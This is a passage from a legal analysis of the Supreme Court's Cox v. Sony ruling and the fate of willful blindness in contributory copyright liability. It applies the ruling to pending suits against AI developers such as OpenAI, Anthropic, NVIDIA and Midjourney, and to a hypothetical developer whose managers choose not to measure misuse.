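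*Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) gives a better answer to this objection than Thomas did. It argues that Congress wrote the safe harbors in 1998 because online copyright law was chaotic. Some trial courts had indicated that a platform could be liable for its users' infringement even if it didn't know about it. The Act gave companies a minimum of protection while courts worked out the rules, so it had a purpose even if the rules they settled on made part of it unnecessary. Sotomayor is still right about the incentive, because contributory liability now gives internet providers little reason to keep their warnings and terminations.

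### What remains of willful blindness

Neither opinion mentions willful blindness, but a short argument shows what *Cox* does to it:

1. Willful blindness to a fact counts, at most, as knowledge of that fact.
2. Knowing that users infringe is no longer enough to make a provider contributorily liable.
3. Willful blindness to users' infringement is therefore not enough either.

A copyright owner could dispute the second premise by reading the decision narrowly. Thomas began by describing a service offered to the general public that the provider knows "some" will use to infringe, which sounds like general knowledge. But Cox knew far more than that, and the Fourth Circuit had treated it as serving known infringers. The narrow reading is therefore hard to defend for internet access, though it is more plausible for companies that store the infringing material themselves.

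The first premise is also open to challenge. Working to stay ignorant goes further than merely knowing, and may suggest that someone wants the infringement to continue. StreamCast's blocking of monitors could be read that way. Yet Thomas allowed only two kinds of proof, and a company that quietly deletes its logs doesn't encourage anyone to infringe. Avoidance can strengthen a case that already includes encouragement. If the company advertises that it keeps no logs so that people can share films without getting caught, the advertisement itself is inducement.

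Willful blindness might still matter in an inducement case when the company avoids learning that what it encourages is unlawful, as Pentalpha did with the fryer patent. For example, a website might urge users to copy a studio's old films while suspecting that its license has expired and refusing to check. The website has plainly encouraged the copying, and a court could treat its blindness as knowledge that the copying infringes. A copyright owner has some basis for this argument because Thomas said that the two routes to copyright liability track patent law, but the *Cox* opinions do not address it.

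Even Sotomayor's approach would not automatically treat blindness as intent. She required substantial certainty, while a person can be willfully blind if he believes a fact is highly probable. But she gave weight to the lack of evidence that Cox had any way to identify the infringers. Her reasoning about Cox would apply less easily to a provider that had a way to identify infringers and disabled it.

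*Aimster* would probably be decided the same way today, but because of the service's tutorial rather than its encryption, which no longer matters much. In *Grokster*, Souter gave instruction in an infringing use as an example of inducement. He also held it against StreamCast that its promotional materials used copyrighted songs as examples and that its software let users search for "Top 40" songs. Aimster's tutorial likewise used copyrighted songs as examples, and its paid club offered Top 40 songs.

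The other route is less secure. Posner put the burden of proof on Aimster, while Thomas requires the copyright owner to show that a service is not capable of substantial lawful use. Posner himself had thought of several lawful uses for Aimster. Thomas also did not settle how much lawful use is enough. In *Grokster*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wanted solid evidence of lawful uses, while Justice Stephen Breyer thought a plausible prospect of them was sufficient. Thomas took his definition from Ginsburg's opinion without mentioning her disagreement with Breyer.

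### Where blindness still counts

Trademark law keeps the *Inwood* rule. Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* describes that rule as older and potentially broader than the rules now governing copyright and patents. A marketplace that deliberately avoids learning about counterfeit listings therefore still runs the risk that Sack described in the eBay case. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to try to narrow trademark liability as well. *Global-Tech* still applies in patent law, so willful blindness can still prove an inducer's knowledge.

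A host can still lose the copyright safe harbor through willful blindness to specific infringements. Losing it matters less than before, because the copyright owner must then prove the host liable, and *Cox* made contributory infringement much harder to prove. The loss matters most when the owner has another claim, such as direct infringement by the host or vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change.

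Willful blindness can also increase damages. Statutory damages are normally capped at $30,000 per work but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful, and courts have accepted willful blindness as proof of willfulness. But a copyright owner must establish liability first, and under *Cox*, contributory liability can't rest on willful blindness.

### Ignored notices

Six days after *Cox*, a federal trial judge in California, Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong, allowed a photographer's company to continue its suit in *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*. The company alleged that Twitter had ignored its takedown notices for 111 works. The judge applied the older test of knowledge and material contribution, and distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Twitter had received notices, taken no action and allegedly infringed willfully. In *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, Goldman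 (2026) objected that Cox had also received many notices. He suspected that the judge had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled.

Grecco's allegations concern knowledge rather than willful blindness, because Grecco said it had told Twitter which images were infringing. If *Cox* applies to hosts as written, ignoring a notice is not enough for contributory liability. The judge rejected inducement, finding that a failure to remove images did not show that Twitter aimed to promote infringement.

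She also allowed a claim of direct infringement, on the theory that Twitter itself displayed the images once it chose not to remove them. *Cox* does not govern that claim. Goldman doubts the theory, and another California judge rejected a similar argument in June in *Art Records v. YouTube*. If appeals courts accept the theory, copyright owners can avoid much of the effect of *Cox* by describing a host's failure to remove material as direct infringement.

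### Critics and defenders

In *Cox v. Sony*, a reply to the ruling's critics, Band (2026) reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, argued that the justices had ignored decades of lower-court precedent and that Congress might have to correct the result. Bercu (2026) answers in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* that the decision did not tell internet providers to ignore infringement. That is true, but Sotomayor objected that the decision left them free to ignore it.

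Cotropia and Gibson defend the result but concede that Thomas mischaracterized precedent and distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent." In a longer article, they argue that the important question is whether a company can stop infringement without also stopping lawful use. Sony could have stopped infringement with the Betamax only by withdrawing it from sale, which would have stopped lawful use too. Cox is in much the same position, because by the time it receives a notice, the transmission is over and Cox cannot verify what was sent. YouTube, by contrast, can watch the allegedly infringing video and remove it.

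This principle would justify treating Twitter differently from Cox, and it is a better reason than any in the *Grecco* footnote, but Thomas did not adopt it. Sprigman (2026), in *Two-and-a-Half Cheers for Cotropia and Gibson on Cox v. Sony*, finds Cotropia and Gibson's defense persuasive but observes that the principle comes from their reading of the opinion's subtext, since Thomas explained very little. Cotropia and Gibson acknowledge that hosts can now argue that they lacked intent even after receiving specific notice. The hosts have the better argument on the text of the opinion.

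No appeals court appears to have resolved the point. The Fifth Circuit may be the first to apply *Cox*, in the record labels' suit against Grande, a Texas internet provider. It had upheld Grande's liability but thrown out a $47 million award, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Sends Grande Case Back to Fifth Circuit After Cox* (2026). In April, the Supreme Court vacated that judgment and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider (*Grande Communications Networks, LLC v. UMG Recordings, Incorporated*, 2026). In July, Grande asked the Fifth Circuit to rule in its favor (*Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court's Decision in Cox Communications*, 2026). UMG Recordings (2026) and the other labels want the case returned to the trial court because, they argue, *Cox* upended the circuit's precedent. Grande provides internet access, as Cox does, so the Fifth Circuit can decide the case without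 addressing hosts.

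## How the cases apply to developers of general-purpose AI models

Before the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, copyright owners had begun winning early rulings against AI developers over infringement by users, based on the developers' knowledge of that infringement. By the end of June 2026, the plaintiffs in two of the best-known suits had dropped those claims. Owners who still sue over what users do with a model mostly argue that the developer encouraged infringement, built a tool for it, or is itself the infringer.

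### The suits so far

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging in part that people could use ChatGPT to obtain copies of its articles. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, let the contributory infringement claim proceed. According to National Law Review's *Liability of AI Platforms for Copyright Infringement* (2025), he asked only whether the companies had reason to investigate infringement by users. He thought they might have had reason to, given widely publicized examples of copied output, remarks by OpenAI representatives about internal disagreements over copyright, and a warning from the Times itself. He also distinguished the Betamax case because OpenAI and Microsoft had a continuing relationship with their users, while Sony had none with people who bought its recorders.

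Judge Stein's test made willful blindness unnecessary because it treated a developer that should have looked the same as one that deliberately avoided looking. He applied the test again in December 2025 to a suit by the publisher Ziff Davis. *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, warned that the Supreme Court might soon make the test a legal error.

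After *Cox*, OpenAI asked for judgment on the claim and the Times abandoned it. In August 2026, Stein dismissed it with prejudice, which bars the newspaper from bringing it again (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). He dismissed Ziff Davis's claims about several newer models, including GPT-5, without prejudice. He also refused to let the Times and a group of regional newspapers allege that Microsoft was more deeply involved in training OpenAI's models, because they had not justified raising this so late (Whitford, *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*, 2026). Because the plaintiffs conceded the main point, Stein never decided how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. In September the parties asked him to rule without a trial on whether training the models was fair use, and in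 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic because its model, Claude, reproduced song lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee dismissed their contributory infringement claim in March 2025 because they had alleged only that unidentified users "might" ask for the lyrics (Loeb & Loeb, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025). The publishers then argued that the guardrails Anthropic had built against reproducing lyrics before they sued were a sign that it knew of the problem (Complete Music Update, *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers*). Lee let the revised claim proceed in October 2025.

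Less than a month after *Cox*, the publishers gave up both the contributory and the vicarious claims in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026). The remaining dispute concerns Anthropic's own copying. Lee scheduled a hearing on it for October 21, 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. In a second suit, Concord moved its contributory claim from Anthropic to two of the company's founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, probably to focus on their personal intent, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026). That claim concerns the downloading of pirated files, so it has little bearing on liability for users' infringement.

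In May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar allowed a claim against NVIDIA to proceed. The company distributes the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit that customers use to build language models. Three authors alleged that it included scripts for downloading and preparing The Pile, a training dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service. In its brief, NVIDIA (2026) added that the download was an optional configuration that worked only if a customer modified the script. Tigar considered the scripts separately from the rest of the toolkit. He accepted the authors' allegations as true, as a judge must when deciding whether to dismiss a claim, and found it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that he dismissed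 the vicarious claim but allowed the authors to try again.

The authors may struggle to prove this, since The Pile also includes Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. And the customers' alleged infringement was copying a dataset, which is different from asking a finished model for a copyrighted text. To use Tigar's approach against a general-purpose model, a copyright owner would need to isolate a part of it that serves only infringement. An ordinary chat box has no such part, but a preset that turns any prompt into a scene with one studio's characters might qualify.

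Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are pursuing an inducement theory against Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to an image generator. They allege that a simple prompt can produce one of their characters without naming it, and that Midjourney uses such images to attract customers (Sterne Kessler, *AI IP Year in Review*). In July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, saying it had neither displayed protected material nor encouraged users to make it (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios answered that their complaints were "replete with allegations" of intent and that the motion ignored vicarious liability (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). Midjourney replied that the studios were blaming it for the conduct of others (MLex, *Midjourney replies,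 supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

The disagreement about display matters most. If Midjourney picked pictures of the studios' characters for its own promotions, it acted much as StreamCast did with copyrighted songs. If users posted the pictures and Midjourney merely left them up, *Cox* favors the company. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion yet. The parties were exchanging evidence in the autumn, and on September 29 a magistrate judge approved the terms on which Midjourney must hand over the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its models, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

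The same studios sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI, in California. In May 2026 a judge found it plausible that generating "near-perfect likenesses" of their characters was both direct and secondary infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026).

### Who makes the copy

Willful blindness affects liability only if someone else is the direct infringer. YouTube stored what its users uploaded, and Cox carried what its subscribers sent, but a model produces the text or picture itself. If that makes the developer the one who copies, the developer is a direct infringer, like the band in the dance hall, and ignorance is no defense. It would still be liable if it deleted its records, and proof that it had avoided knowing could increase the damages.

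Courts decide who made a copy by asking whose "volition" caused it. Michael Goodyear illustrates the idea in Issues in Science and Technology's *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* with one court's question, "who actually presses the button"? When a company ran digital video recorders on its own premises for customers at home, the customers made the copies because they chose the programs. AI developers want courts to find that their users, likewise, make the copies. The AI search company Perplexity has told a New York judge that it is not liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

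The comparison works well for a user who pastes in the opening of a novel and asks for the next chapter, but badly for Goodyear's imaginary student, Shane, who asks Claude for a love song and gets lyrics close to Taylor Swift's "Love Story." Shane made the request but did not choose the song. Neither did Anthropic, although it chose the training data and could filter the output. The studios' allegation about bare prompts matters because the less a user specifies, the harder it is to say that the user selected the work, and the stronger the case for treating the developer as the direct infringer.

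In 2024, Goodyear proposed avoiding the choice by treating the AI system as a legal person and the direct infringer. The developer would then be secondarily liable if it induced the infringement, or if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. *Cox* has since eliminated the second basis for liability. If the proposal were adopted today, a copyright owner would have a claim against an AI system with no money, and usually no contributory claim against its developer.

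### Hosted models and released weights

A developer that hosts its model runs every prompt on computers it controls, so it can filter output, close accounts and keep records. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from the period before it installed a filter to block reproduction of copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

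Other developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own machine. A developer that does only this sees no prompts and has no logs to delete, which puts it in a position similar to Sony's after selling a Betamax. Unlike a Betamax, which came with no films, a model can sometimes reproduce works from its training data. If a court decided that the weights contain copies of those works, releasing them could be direct infringement.

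In 2025 Stein treated the continuing relationship with users as a reason to hold a hosted service to a higher standard than Sony. *Cox* makes that relationship much less important to contributory liability, since Cox had a continuing relationship with every subscriber. The relationship still matters for vicarious liability, which depends on control and direct profit from the infringement. A company that charges more for more images may profit more directly from infringing images than Cox did from its subscribers' infringement.

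A developer that hosts a model does not necessarily qualify for the copyright safe harbor. Section 512(c) covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user." Those words fit a pirated novel that a user uploads to a chatbot, but they fit poorly when the model writes a chapter in reply, because the user supplied only the request. A developer could argue that it stores saved conversations at the user's direction, but this would protect only the storage. The takedown procedure also fits poorly, because the model can still produce a similar answer after a saved one is deleted. Releasing weights involves no storage for users.

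### A developer that stops looking

Suppose a company hosts a general-purpose model, and its staff think it highly probable that many users are making it reproduce recent novels. A researcher proposes to sample prompts to measure how often this happens. The managers cancel the study and stop keeping prompts, and one of them writes that the company is better off not knowing the figure. The company has never promoted the model for copying books. In this hypothetical, the users are the direct infringers.

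The company seems to meet both requirements of *Global-Tech*, since it believed the fact and acted to avoid confirming it. But the study would have given it mostly general knowledge, in the form of a percentage and a few examples, while the prompts would have shown which account asked for which book.

Under Posner's reasoning in *Aimster*, both decisions would probably count as knowledge. The company has an advantage over Aimster because people use its model for many lawful purposes, so the outcome would depend on Posner's cost test. If the copying was substantial and a filter for long passages from known books was cheap, the company would lose. It would also struggle to show that the copying was too small to matter, because it canceled the study that could have measured it.

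If a court applied Sack's reasoning in *Tiffany* outside trademark law, the deleted prompts would be more damaging than the canceled study, because he was concerned with companies that shield themselves from learning of particular infringements. eBay could point to its fraud engine and its spending on trust and safety, but this company has nothing similar.

*Viacom* would help the company, provided the safe harbor covered its output. The company had no duty to monitor, and Stanton would have attributed to it only the knowledge it would have gained by looking. To find the infringing prompts, it would have had to read all of them. A novelist would need to show that the canceled study would have found copies of her book, and she probably could not do so with the prompts gone. Even if she showed this, the company would lose only its safe harbor.

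Under the majority opinion in *Cox*, she could not go on to prove contributory infringement on these facts, because the company did nothing to encourage copying and the model has substantial lawful uses. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also concludes that a developer's awareness of misuse is not enough, but it predicts that internal messages will be important evidence of intent. The manager's message shows a wish not to know, but it does not show that the manager wanted users to infringe.

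Sotomayor's concurrence makes the question closer. Cox could not tell who in a household was infringing, whereas this company could have linked prompts to accounts but chose to stop doing so. Its model also writes out the copied pages, which helps infringers more directly than an internet connection does. Still, the managers only suspected misuse by users in general, and Sotomayor wanted something near certainty. They would probably win under her approach too, though that outcome is less certain.

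Now suppose the managers had planned to delete prompts before anyone mentioned novels, because users tell chatbots about their health and their marriages. The deletion would then be a privacy measure, not a step to avoid knowledge. Privacy is a weaker explanation for canceling the study if the researcher could have counted copied passages without recording who asked for them. *Global-Tech* does not address mixed motives, so a court applying the older cases would have to decide which reason motivated the managers. A privacy policy also does not entitle a company to destroy relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

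The older cases are harder to apply to specific complaints. If a publisher sends a developer prompts that reproduce its novels, the developer has actual knowledge, and nobody needs to prove willful blindness. But it is less clear what the developer knows than it was when Tiffany reported a listing to eBay. The publisher usually found the prompts by testing the model, so the complaint proves that the model can copy the book but doesn't identify a user who made it do so. A complaint about an account that is selling copies made with the model would be closer to *Tiffany*.

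Under *Cox* as written, the company could ignore both complaints without becoming contributorily liable. Frankfurt Kurnit reads the *Grecco* ruling against Twitter as establishing, at least provisionally, that *Cox* does not protect willful blindness to specific infringement. The support for that reading is weak, because it rests on a footnote in a case about notices that Twitter had actually received.

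### What each rule encourages

Under the rules that required specific knowledge, a company took a risk by studying misuse, because if its researchers found particular infringements, it had to act on them or face liability. A company that found nothing specific was safer. Even precautions could count against a developer. In Concord's suit, the publishers used Anthropic's guardrails as evidence of what it knew. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), published three weeks before the *Cox* decision, warned that requiring actual knowledge would encourage AI companies to ignore obvious risks, while liability without knowledge would burden innovation.

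*Cox* avoided that dilemma by making intent the test. A developer can now measure and record how often its model reproduces books without becoming contributorily liable merely because it knows the answer and does nothing. Filters still have some defensive value because they help show that a company discourages infringement. They matter most to a company whose advertising suggests that it promotes infringement, since under *Grokster* a failure to filter can support other evidence of intent.

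Looking for infringement still carries some risk, because opponents can obtain logs in a lawsuit and knowledge can make direct infringement willful. Google's response to *Cox* suggests how companies may weigh such risks. Textbook publishers had sued Google over advertisements for counterfeit books and sought takedown notices sent by others. Google dropped its safe harbor defense, and the judge held that the publishers no longer needed the notices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026).

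Direct liability would have a much stronger effect than any of these rules. If a developer owed damages for every infringing output, whether or not it knew about the copying, ignorance would not protect it, and it would have good reason to find and stop the copying. The dispute about volition may therefore affect how closely developers watch their models more than any remaining dispute about willful blindness.

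### Fraud and cyberattacks

*Cox* interprets copyright law, so it does not settle who is liable when someone uses a model to write a convincing message impersonating a victim's bank, or to break into a hospital's network. The argument about direct infringement does not apply to such cases either. Copying a protected work can be infringement regardless of the copier's intent, but fraud requires an intent to deceive, which a developer usually lacks when a swindler uses its model to draft a message.

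A victim might instead accuse the developer of aiding and abetting, which generally requires knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. Under *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, general knowledge is a weak basis for such a claim. A developer that knows some of its users are criminals is in much the same position as the social media companies and gun manufacturers in those cases. The developer is more exposed if its staff have seen a particular account running a scam and keep serving it. Willful blindness can still matter because knowledge is part of the test. A manager who tells investigators to stop just before they identify the account may have less protection than in a copyright case, although courts differ on whether avoiding knowledge is enough for aiding and abetting.

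Negligence law asks what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Failing to study misuse can itself be the fault, so a developer gains nothing by avoiding that knowledge. But courts are often reluctant to make a business pay for a stranger's deliberate crime or for purely financial losses. A developer may also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from many claims over information that other people provide. Courts have not settled whether it covers text that a model generates.

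### Whether developers should have a stricter duty

The best argument for a stricter duty is that developers can do more to prevent infringement than Cox could. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* points out that they design and control their models, and can prevent some infringing output by removing a copyrighted book from the training data. Cotropia and Gibson's test, based on whether a company can stop infringement without also stopping lawful use, also supports a stricter duty. Blocking a model from reciting forty pages of a novel leaves nearly all its other uses alone, while cutting off a family's internet connection stops everything the family does online. Without a duty, developers that spend money on preventing infringement have to compete with developers that don't.

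Goodyear objects that absolute liability would deter new companies and strengthen OpenAI and Meta, and that no developer can predict every prompt and output. Leval's concern in the Vimeo case also applies. Whether a passage is licensed or is fair use often depends on facts that a filter cannot detect, so a developer afraid of damages would block quotations and parodies too. A duty to monitor would require developers to read private conversations. Developers that release weights could not fulfill that duty, so it might in effect forbid release.

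These objections are strong against a duty to prevent all infringement but weaker against a duty to respond to what a developer has learned. Goodyear proposes the second kind of duty and calls it "notice-and-revision." A developer that learned of a specific problem, such as Shane's lyrics, would have to take steps to prevent similar output. It could not escape the duty by canceling its own studies, because complaints would still arrive. Courts would still have to decide how similar is too similar, and how much a small developer must spend on one complaint. A duty triggered only by complaints would also miss copying that no owner has noticed. Extending the duty to what the developer's own staff discover would help, but it would also restore some of the incentive not to look.

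Goodyear expected courts to create this duty through contributory liability. After *Cox*, Congress would have to create it, or the Supreme Court would have to reconsider a rule it announced only this year.
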